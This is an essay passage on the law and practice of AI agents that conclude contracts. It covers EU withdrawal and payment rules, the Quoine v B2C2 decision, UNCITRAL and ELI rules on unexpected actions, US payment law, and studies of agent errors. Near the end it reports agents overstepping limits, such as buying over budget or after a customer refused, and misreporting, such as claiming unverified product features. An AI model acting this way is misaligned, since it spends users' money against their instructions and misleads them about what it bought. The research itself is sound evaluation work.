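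Most of the Directive does not apply to flights or package holidays, but the button rule and article 22 do. Article 22 requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader relies on a pre-ticked box instead, the consumer can reclaim the extra payment. In the example of the holiday for under $3,000, an EU traveller could reclaim the price of travel insurance if the airline's site had ticked the box and the agent left it ticked. If the agent ticked the box, the airline could argue that the traveller had expressly consented.

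### Correcting an order before it goes through

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gives customers a chance to catch mistakes. According to EU Monitor, an online contract must explain, among other things, the technical steps for concluding it and how to identify and correct typing errors before ordering. Article 11 requires the seller to provide effective technical means for making these corrections and to acknowledge the order electronically without undue delay.

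This rule also applies to business contracts, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Only parties who are not consumers can opt out (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *EU Digital Law. Art 11 E-Commerce D. Placing of the order*). The correction duty also does not apply to contracts concluded exclusively by email or equivalent individual communications, so it does not cover two companies' agents that negotiate a supply contract by email.

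The Directive leaves the consequences for the contract to national law. In the UK, which kept its version after leaving the EU, a customer who had no means of correcting an error can rescind the contract unless a court orders otherwise. This is close to the American rule, except that the UK customer does not have to show that an error occurred.

An agent can read a correction page and change an order, so it can use the means of correction that the seller provides. But the page may not reveal the mistake. If the user mistakenly typed 100 mugs into the agent, the seller's page shows 100 mugs, which matches the agent's instruction. Only the user could notice the error, and the user never sees the page. The European Law Institute proposes amending article 11 to require sellers to let either the customer or the customer's agent make corrections. This would help with mistakes the agent makes when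 filling in the order, but not with the user's own mistakes.

### Cancelling afterwards

For many online purchases, an EU consumer can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts when the goods arrive or, for services, when the contract is made. The trader must refund the price and standard delivery. The consumer usually pays to return the goods, and is liable for any value they lost because the consumer handled them more than was needed to inspect them.

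This right of withdrawal suits automated contracting because it does not depend on who made the contract or why. A user who opens a parcel and finds the wrong headphones can return them without proving that the agent made a mistake. For services, the 14 days run from the date of the contract even if the agent has not reported it, so the user may lose part of the period. The trader must send a confirmation that the consumer can keep, but if it goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the user may not see it in time.

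The right of withdrawal does not cover many purchases where an agent's mistake would be expensive. The exceptions include personalised goods, perishable food, and hotel rooms, car hire and leisure services for specific dates. Flights are outside the withdrawal rules, so a traveller whose agent accepted a non-refundable fare cannot use this right to recover the fare.

An agent might also waive the right of withdrawal. A consumer loses this right for a fully performed service, or for digital content once supply has begun, if they expressly asked for an early start and acknowledged the loss. Sellers often put this request and acknowledgement in a tick box at checkout, and an agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to tick it. As with the order button, it is unsettled whether the agent's tick counts as the consumer's acknowledgement, but the button is meant to warn the user, while ticking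 the box could remove their way out of the contract. A sensible mandate would forbid the agent from waiving withdrawal rights.

Since June 19, 2026, the date the European Commission gives for the new rules, traders have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. It must be labeled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, according to Mondaq's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The consumer then confirms the withdrawal in a second step, according to a separate Mondaq commentary. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023), the duty covers all distance contracts that carry a right of withdrawal, if the trader lets consumers conclude them through a website or app.

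A user whose agent did the shopping may never have visited the shop's site. The Council's text partly addresses this problem by stating that consumers should not have to download an app to withdraw from a contract they made without it, and that traders could provide links to the withdrawal function. A link in the order confirmation would be an easy way to reach these users.

Enforcement varies between countries. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reports that, shortly before the June deadline, France and Germany had written the rules into national law but Belgium had not. In Lithuania, a trader without the withdrawal button risks a fine of €500 to €5,000, according to the law firm Sorainen.

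### Approving the payment

In the EU, the payment can require a person's attention even if the contract does not. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, points out that an agent's purchase must satisfy strong customer authentication whenever money is transferred. This means proving the payer's identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

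EU rules tie the authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. The payer must be able to see both, and if either changes, the approval is no longer valid. A user therefore cannot authenticate "up to €200 at any shop" this way, because the payee and exact amount are not yet set. This rule comes nearest of those in this section to requiring confirmation of each deal, but it covers only the payee and the amount. A person who approves €180 to a named shop has not necessarily seen what the shop is selling or on what terms.

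Banks can waive the check for online payments of up to €30 (within cumulative limits), payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, payments that their fraud analysis rates as low-risk, and some corporate payment systems. If the shop triggers a card payment under an earlier permission, as with a subscription, the user authenticates when granting the permission and not for every charge. A price-triggered purchase could work this way. The user can claim a refund of such a charge within eight weeks if the permission did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected.

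If the payer's bank fails to require strong authentication, the payer bears the loss from an unauthorised payment only if they acted fraudulently. This rule protects people against theft more than against a poor choice by their agent. The sales contract is separate, so a user who gets a payment reversed may still owe the shop the price.

These rules come from the EU's 2015 second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement to replace the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The regulation has a transition period of well over a year, so the 2015 rules still govern payments by agents. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation would have expressly covered payments that a merchant triggers and required strong authentication when the payer first gives permission.

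### Asking for a human

Some rules let a person request a human in an automated process without requiring anyone to review every contract. One covers financial services sold to consumers online. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) explains that a consumer who deals with a robo-adviser or chatbot can request human intervention. According to the Council's text, this help should be free and available during business hours before the contract is made. Afterwards, the consumer can request it in justified cases. The seller has to provide a human only if somebody asks, so a user whose agent deals directly with the chatbot may never use the right.

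The same law includes a safeguard that works better with agents. If a consumer receives the required information less than a day before the contract, the seller must send a reminder, one to seven days after the contract, of the right to withdraw. Because an agent can find and accept a loan within minutes, sellers would often have to send this reminder, and the user would hear about the contract while there was still time to cancel.

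Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies beyond finance. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is an online lender automatically refusing a loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

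However, article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the individual or made with the individual's explicit consent. The company must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It does not have to show them the terms beforehand. A company that ignores these duties risks a fine and a claim for compensation, but article 22 does not cancel the contract.

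Article 22 fits shopping agents poorly because an agent that buys a kettle carries out its user's request, whereas a lender decides something about an applicant. The purchase creates a debt, so a user could argue that it has a legal effect, but a user who asked for the kettle would struggle to complain that a machine had decided to buy it. The argument is stronger if the agent's provider had built a profile of the user and chose an expensive loan on that basis. A company cannot rely on article 22, because the right belongs to individuals.

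### Are contracting tools high-risk AI?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Contracting tools are not high-risk in general under the Act, although some commentary treats them that way. Apart from AI built into certain regulated products, a system is high-risk mainly because the Act lists its intended use. Several listed uses concern contracts, such as assessing an individual's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and recruiting staff. Ordinary shopping, office procurement and negotiation with suppliers are not listed.

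An AI tool that screens job applicants and sends out employment contracts would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that orders printer paper would not, even if both ran on the same model. The European Law Institute wrote in 2023, before legislators had settled the Act's final text, that the high-risk category "could eventually include" consumers' digital assistants. The European Commission can add uses to the list only within areas the Act already names. Access to essential private services is one of these, so an entry for new financial uses is easier to imagine than one for shopping in general.

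Even for a high-risk system, article 14 does not require a person to approve each contract. It requires the developer to design the system so that staff at the business using it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A lender's staff must therefore be able to supervise its scoring software, but article 14 gives a loan applicant no right to see the terms before the applicant's own agent accepts them. These duties begin in December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and later for AI in regulated products.

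## Who bears the result when an agent does something unexpected?

The user usually bears the result. The law normally treats an agent's order as its user's order, even if the order surprises the user. Whether the user can get out of the order depends mostly on what the counterparty knew, unless the two sides agreed on a different rule beforehand.

Suppose a manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 100 pumps. The agent orders 1,000 at the supplier's listed price of $200 each, and the supplier's system accepts. The manufacturer meant to spend $20,000 and now appears to owe $200,000. The order is an unexpected action, meaning one that the user did not foresee and, under most tests, could not reasonably have foreseen. The American rule on individuals' input errors does not help the manufacturer, because no person typed the wrong number. Nor does consumer law, because the buyer is a firm.

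### The Quoine trades

The best-known decision on this problem is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a dispute over 13 cryptocurrency trades that computers made overnight. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded Bitcoin for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to set these offers.

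On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing orders. No warning appeared because warnings were turned off. Over the next six days, the exchange slowly ran out of orders. Because of the shortage, its software flagged two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as possibly unable to repay, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

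By then the best price came from B2C2, another market-maker. Its software normally set prices based on other traders' orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to use a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum if it found too few orders, so that it could keep running. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum, worth roughly 12 Bitcoin, for 3,092 Bitcoin.

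At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five appeal judges held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one side from a contract if it made a serious mistake and the other side knew. Singapore law has two versions. At common law, a contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. In equity, a more flexible body of judge-made law, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

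Both versions depend on what someone knew, but no one involved knew of the trades when they happened. So the trial judge looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, but also counted what he knew after that, up to the moment the contract formed. Otherwise, someone could learn of a counterparty's mistake, leave the software running to profit from it, and plead ignorance because the program was written before they learned of the mistake.

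The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They found that he did not. He had thought such trades unlikely and chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions. He had lowered it from 50 Bitcoin to 10. He also knew nothing about Quoine's password problem until after the trades.

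Quoine had a further difficulty, because the majority thought its customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract. Both sides' trading programs had done what their designers intended.

Under the majority's reasoning, human awareness matters only before the contract forms. The traders had chosen a method in which they would not know whether a contract would form, or on what terms. They had not bargained for a right to review or confirm the result, so the court refused to give them one. Boonen's email had no effect because it came after the contract had formed.

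This gives firms a reason not to watch what their agents do. If B2C2 had employed someone to watch the market overnight, that person might have noticed Quoine's failure, and B2C2 could have lost its windfall. The equitable version limits the advantage of not watching, since it covers things a firm should have known, but it also requires unconscionable conduct.

The manufacturer has a better case than Quoine did in that its agent did not work as intended and quantity is plainly a term of the contract. The manufacturer would probably still lose, because the supplier's programmer did not set out to profit from wrong quantities. The answer would change if an employee of the supplier saw the order, realised it was a mistake and let the system accept it.

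It is uncertain how far the decision applies to AI agents. The majority stressed that both sides used deterministic programs. Unlike Boonen, the developer of a language model does not choose a price or quantity for a customer's contract, so a court would learn little from what the developer knew. The majority also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". For an AI agent, that person would usually be the user, whose knowledge seems the more natural thing for a court to examine.

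### What a reasonable trader would have thought

Lord Mance, who dissented, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned of them could only have thought that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that Boonen himself had thought so. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Lord Mance wrote, and he did not believe the parties had submitted to whatever their computers did.

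Lord Mance thought the majority's approach asked too much of a party trying to escape the contract. It required Quoine to show that Boonen either foresaw the accident or believed that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. When people make a contract themselves, a court considers the state of the market on the day, which often shows whether a price can be serious. Lord Mance saw no reason to ignore this evidence just because the parties had left the trading to computers.

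The majority had called a similar test artificial, since it requires the court to imagine people in a process designed to work without them. Lord Mance replied that contract law already depends on what a reasonable person would have understood. Under his approach, a court can make up for the missing human review afterwards by considering whether anyone who had looked at the contract would have seen the error.

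His test allows a contract to be reversed only if the error is fundamental and obvious and the reversal would not harm the other side or third parties. The last condition can be hard to meet when software trades quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although B2C2 did not argue that this prevented a reversal.

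Lord Mance's test seems fairer for an error as glaring as Quoine's, but it would not help much with plausible errors. A price 250 times the market rate is absurd for any buyer. But a seller who receives an order for 1,000 pumps at the listed price might think the manufacturer is opening a new plant, so the manufacturer would probably lose under this test too. A two-person repair shop that received 1,000 pumps would have a much better case.

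### The UN rule on unexpected actions

Article 8 of the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with the problem directly. The Model Law starts from the principle that the user bears the risk of the system's output. Under article 8, the counterparty loses the right to rely on an action only if two things are true:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

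Both conditions are necessary, so a blameless user must still honour the contract if the counterparty had no reason for suspicion.

UNCITRAL explains in its Guide that the first condition depends on what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, rather than what the user actually expected. The purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and the parties' usual practice all matter. Information about how the system works may matter too, although UNCITRAL accepts that users might not understand it. If an agent's developer clearly warns that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, the warning may therefore weaken the user's position, because it makes a wrong quantity easier to expect.

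Article 8 covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a person's typing mistake. If the manufacturer's buyer had typed 1,000 into the instruction, the agent would have followed it, and the firm would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The manufacturer can probably satisfy the first condition, because a buyer who asks for 100 pumps does not reasonably expect 1,000. The second condition depends on what the supplier could see. If the manufacturer had bought 100 pumps every month for three years, the supplier should arguably have questioned a tenfold increase. If this was the manufacturer's first order, the supplier had nothing to compare it with, and the manufacturer would owe $200,000. Even if the manufacturer met both conditions, it would not have a contract for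 100 pumps and would have to order again, because article 8 only stops the supplier from relying on the agent's order.

Article 8 does not specify exactly when the counterparty must have known, or who must prove what. If knowledge the next morning is enough, the rule resembles Lord Mance's approach. If the counterparty must have known when the contract was formed, the rule is closer to the majority's, although a court could still ask what a reasonable person would have noticed.

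Countries that adopt the Model Law can leave out article 8. UNCITRAL made it optional because many of those involved thought that existing law could handle unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. The parties can also agree on a different rule, such as an exchange's own procedure for reversing mistaken trades.

### A more protective rule for consumers

In May 2025, the European Law Institute published a proposal for legislation, the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The Institute uses "digital assistant" to mean software that helps a consumer make or carry out contracts. Article 6 covers letting the consumer confirm or object to an action beforehand, and article 22 covers an action that has already gone wrong.

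According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. The Institute describes this limit as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. It resembles the first condition in article 8 of the Model Law, but the Institute's description has no counterpart to the second, under which the user avoids responsibility only if the other side had reason to know that the action was unexpected.

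That difference determines the outcome of most ordinary cases. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant for one garden pump and it orders ten. A shop that sells to thousands of strangers has no reason to think the order is a mistake. Article 8 would hold the homeowner to the contract, while a rule based on reasonable expectations would probably release them.

The shop might then have packed and posted ten pumps for nothing. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also thought some liability rules might overburden the companies that supply assistants and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the rules in general but warned that some went too far. The rules address suppliers' liability to third parties, so a trader need not always bear the loss.

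### Agreeing on the risk in advance

Businesses that trade regularly can settle these questions themselves. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published on May 28, 2026, that the Institute's governing bodies had not yet approved. The terms are meant for a framework agreement between two firms, or for the rules that an online marketplace sets for its business users.

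The agreement can first define which systems are eligible by listing particular products, setting technical or functional requirements, or accepting any suitable system. Each side promises to use an eligible one. If the agreement lists only the manufacturer's purchasing system and one of its employees lets a general-purpose assistant place orders, the draft offers three possible consequences. The agreement's terms might not cover the order, the manufacturer might be in breach, or it might have to honour the order and compensate the supplier for any loss. The third option can also stop the manufacturer from arguing that the order was unexpected.

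Where the agreement sets limits or goals for the systems, each side must make sure its own settings match. If the agreement capped orders at 500 pumps and the manufacturer forgot to set that cap in its agent, it might not be bound by the order for 1,000 but could face a claim for breaking its promise about the settings.

Both sides also promise not to challenge a contract solely because no authorised person supervised or intervened. This promise gives firms the effect of the Model Law's article 5 in countries that have not enacted it. The manufacturer could still challenge the contract for mistake or on any other legal ground.

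The firms then have to decide what counts as what the draft calls an "unexpected outcome". Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three definitions, and the result of the pump dispute can depend on which one the firms choose. Suppose the framework agreement allows orders of up to 2,000 pumps.

- **Outside the limits or purposes in the contract.** The order is not unexpected, because 1,000 is below the agreed maximum.
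- **Not reasonable for the parties to expect.** The order is probably unexpected if the manufacturer has always bought about 100. With no such history, it is hard to say.
- **Different from the limits or goals the user set.** The order is unexpected, because the manufacturer set a goal of 100.

The definition based on the user's settings favors the manufacturer most, but the supplier may not be able to see those settings. A supplier that accepts this definition should at least require a reliable record of what the user told the agent and when. The definition based on the contract is easier to check, but it only helps if the firms set tight limits. A cap of 2,000 might suit the busiest month but give no protection during the rest of the year.

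Finally, the firms choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. The draft gives them four options, A to D. Three of them require prompt notice, but only option D specifies what happens if the notice is late or missing. The table assumes that the order for 1,000 pumps was unexpected under the firms' agreement.

| Option | The manufacturer objects the same day | It first notices three weeks later |
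|---|---|---|
| A: the user is not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| B: the user can object, and both sides review the action | Not bound if the supplier agrees | Bound unless the supplier agrees anyway |
| C: the user is not bound but must give prompt notice | Not bound | Unclear |
| D: the user is not bound if it gives prompt notice | Not bound | Bound |

Under Option D, the manufacturer can let its agent order without approval, but a person has to discover a bad order quickly or the firm must pay for it. It would be sensible to replace "prompt" with a number of hours, and to send the supplier's confirmations to a named person as well as to the agent, since the agent that made the mistake may otherwise be the only recipient.

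Under option C the manufacturer can also keep the order by giving prompt notice, which is useful if it can use 1,000 pumps after all. But this choice gives it a reason to wait and see whether the price rises, so a short deadline matters here too. Option B gives the manufacturer little more than a right to ask, since the supplier can refuse.

Options A, C and D are harsher on the supplier than article 8, because they release the manufacturer even if the order looked normal. None of the four makes the manufacturer pay the costs of a supplier that has already built or shipped the pumps. A supplier with pumps in stock may not mind, as it can sell them to someone else. One that makes pumps to order would want a cancellation charge or a higher price.

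### Getting the money back

American payment law can move the loss again, because banks and card companies apply different rules from those that govern the sale. These payment rules mostly protect people against payments they did not authorise, so they help less when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, which is one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But a transfer does not normally count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the card or another means of access. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission.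 An AI agent that buys ten pumps instead of one looks very similar to that relative. If software is only the consumer's tool, the argument for a refund is even weaker, because no other person started the transfer.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It recognises apparent as well as actual authority, so a purchase can count as authorised if the cardholder made it reasonably appear authorised. A consumer can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This works well if the agent ordered one pump and the seller sent ten. If the agent ordered ten, the seller delivered what the contract required, so the consumer would first need a reason why the contract is not binding.

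Card networks' dispute rules usually place fraud losses from online purchases on the merchant, unless the card issuer verified the buyer. If the bank accepts a customer's claim that an agent's purchase was fraudulent, the merchant could therefore lose the payment, even when contract law entitles it to the money. The merchant could still pursue the customer for the price, but that is rarely worth the trouble for a few garden pumps.

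The manufacturer cannot use Regulation E, which protects only consumer accounts. The $50 limit in Regulation Z also covers business credit cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree with the issuer to accept more liability. But a firm is more likely to pay $200,000 by bank transfer. Most such transfers between businesses are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the American states have adopted.

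Under Article 4A, if the bank and the manufacturer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order that passes as the manufacturer's, whether or not anyone authorised it. The manufacturer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order did not come from someone it trusted with payments or someone who got in through its own systems, but that will not help when its own agent sent the order.

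Another rule covers payment errors. Suppose the manufacturer and the bank agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the manufacturer followed it but the bank did not. If the procedure would have caught the error, the manufacturer does not have to pay the part of the transfer that exceeds what it intended. This would help if the agent bought 100 pumps and then sent $200,000 instead of $20,000. If the agent ordered 1,000 pumps and paid the correct invoice, the error is in the purchase, and the bank can fairly point out that the payment matched the debt.

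The seller's terms may matter more than any of this. Suppose the pump supplier accepts unused stock within 30 days for a fee of 15%. The manufacturer can then return the 900 pumps it does not need for $27,000 plus freight, instead of paying $180,000 to keep them. Other sellers treat every order from a customer's account as the customer's own and refuse returns.

A party can rely on a term only if the term is part of the contract. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Four weeks before the trades in dispute, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", which would have covered the disputed trades. But all five appeal judges agreed that the statement was not part of the contract. A seller or platform that wants a right to reverse agents' mistakes should put it in the main terms and make users accept it.

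### Does liability make users supervise their agents?

The usual argument for holding users liable is that liability makes them more careful. The manufacturer chose to use an agent, set the agent's spending limit and is the only party that knows it wanted 100 pumps. It has more reason to set a maximum quantity or have someone check large orders if it, rather than the supplier, has to pay for the other 900.

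The outcome in Quoine fits this argument, although the majority did not rely on it. Quoine had failed to update a program and left a warning switched off. Its software also did not check whether customers owned the Bitcoin it was selling for them, and it sold 3,000 for a customer who had about 13.5. These safeguards were cheap, and only Quoine could have installed them. Lord Mance answered that the same accident could happen without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse ate through a cable, and that the law must be able to give relief then too. In such a case, letting B2C2 keep its windfall would do little to make anybody more careful.

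The argument has a bigger weakness for consumers, who cannot judge how likely an agent is to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one purchase out of 500. Someone who uses it for 50 purchases a year will see such a mistake about once in ten years, so even a careful user may conclude that it never makes them. A provider that handles a million purchases a year will see 2,000 such mistakes. It can find out what went wrong, correct the software and spread the cost of refunds over all its customers. Participants in the Institute's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders" for similar reasons.

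This reply supports making the provider pay, which is different from releasing the consumer at the seller's expense. The shop that posted ten garden pumps did not design the assistant and knows no more about its error rate than the homeowner does. A rule like article 22 therefore works best if the shop can recover its loss from the provider. If it cannot, shops may refuse orders from agents, and consumers would lose the service that the rule was supposed to make safer.

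Still, only the consumer knows what they wanted. A provider can notice that ten pumps is an unusual order for a small garden, but only the homeowner can confirm that it is wrong. If the provider had to pay for such mistakes, it would have a reason to ask the consumer about unusual orders and let ordinary ones through.

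## How often do agents agree to the wrong thing?

The error rate depends mostly on the kind of mistake. In experiments where no person checked each deal, newer models rarely exceeded their user's budget. They much more often took the first acceptable offer, missed a slightly better product or left a box ticked that the user might have wanted unticked. Most of the figures come from simulated shops and markets, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it would happen to an ordinary shopper.

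An agent can break a limit the user stated, make a poor deal within the limits, accept terms the user never considered, or repeat one error across many contracts. A person who sees a summary at checkout is likely to catch a broken limit but much less likely to catch the other three problems.

### Breaking a stated limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over the price of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to reject anything above it, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. With 50 products and five budgets, there were about 20,000 negotiations, each lasting up to 30 rounds.

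Buyer agents agreed to prices above their budgets at rates ranging from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Even OpenAI's o3, which negotiated best overall, had a rate of 2.73%. Seller agents agreed to prices below cost at rates of 0.31% to 7.91%.

Buyers' agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. In some of these cases the budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so the agent should have walked away. The risk is therefore lower than the averages suggest for a user whose limit comfortably covers the price, and higher for a user with little money.

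Agents seem to keep to limits more easily when nobody is bargaining. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products on a page. In some tests, the instructions named a budget, a colour or a brand, and only one product matched. Each model had 50 attempts per task and product category. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models made almost no mistakes, and older models made more. GPT-4.1 also took part in the negotiations, where its out-of-budget rate was 2.18%. The difference may be due to the many messages it received from a seller who wanted a higher price.

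A test that counts only completed deals would miss these breaches and might even reward them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, therefore treats accepting a price beyond the agent's own limit as a critical violation.

Users set limits on more than price. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave eight freely downloadable models 100 shopping trials each. Depending on the model, the final cart was exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. Some failures would have done a user little harm, because the weakest model often ran out of turns before it finished. But Qwen3.5-35B reached the user's goal in 66 trials and had exactly the right cart in only 49, which suggests it tended to add things nobody asked for.

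An agent can also exceed its limits by buying something the user has refused. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 shopped for a simulated customer, and nearly 80% of its errors at the "buy now" step were purchases it made without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly said no. This is a share of errors, not of purchases, so it doesn't show how often the agent made such purchases.

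Other breaches are harder to spot. *Shopping Companion* (2026) used a language model to classify 69 shopping runs that GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them, the agent claimed that a product had some feature, such as being safe for pets, without confirming it, usually by guessing from the product's title. A user who asked for a pet-safe product would see nothing wrong in the agent's description of its choice.

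### A poor deal within the limits

An agent can stay within its budget and still overpay. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents a budget 20% above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail. Often, the seller had asked for the budget early on and the buyer's agent had revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards the budget.

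Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount fell as the budget rose, and was nearly nine percentage points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest. A spending limit can therefore act as a target, so a user who allows $3,000 for a holiday may pay more than one who allows $2,500 for the same trip.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a wider choice of sellers. They built a simulated market, mostly at Microsoft, in which agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with a simple formula:

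utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a suitable one for $18 scores $22. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the same meal scores minus $18.

When the agents received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. In a realistic search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

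Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents agree to the wrong thing partly because they favor whoever answers first. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The customer loses nothing if the later proposals are no better, but an agent that pays before they arrive can't know whether they are.

The layout of a page has a similar effect. Allouah and colleagues shuffled their eight products and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random, across nearly 4,000 choices per model. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and at least five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

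The agents also missed small advantages. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Sellers can exploit such weaknesses without lying. When another model rewrote a product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. However, three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect.

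### Do newer models still do this?

Studies from 2026 use different tasks, so they show only whether similar problems still occur. The preference for the first option still does. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent choosing between two products took the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, and in about 65% when other cues were weak. The models in that study include the fairly old GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

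The evidence on bargaining is stronger. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, run a simulated business for a year and negotiate with suppliers. Accepting a supplier's opening quote scores 0.50 on its bargaining measure. Every model did better than that, from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Opus 4.7, but none got a supplier down to cost. The agents also almost never walked away. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

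The most realistic trial is *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In December 2025, 69 of its employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with $100 each to spend. Each employee gave an interview of less than ten minutes, after which the agents worked without any human sign-off. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

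Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it assigned some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The employees barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals. They rated them as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what sellers had asked for. If people can't recognise a poor deal when they look back at a list of results, reviewing a deal before it is made is unlikely to help much unless they also see what a better one would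 be.

### Accepting terms the user never considered

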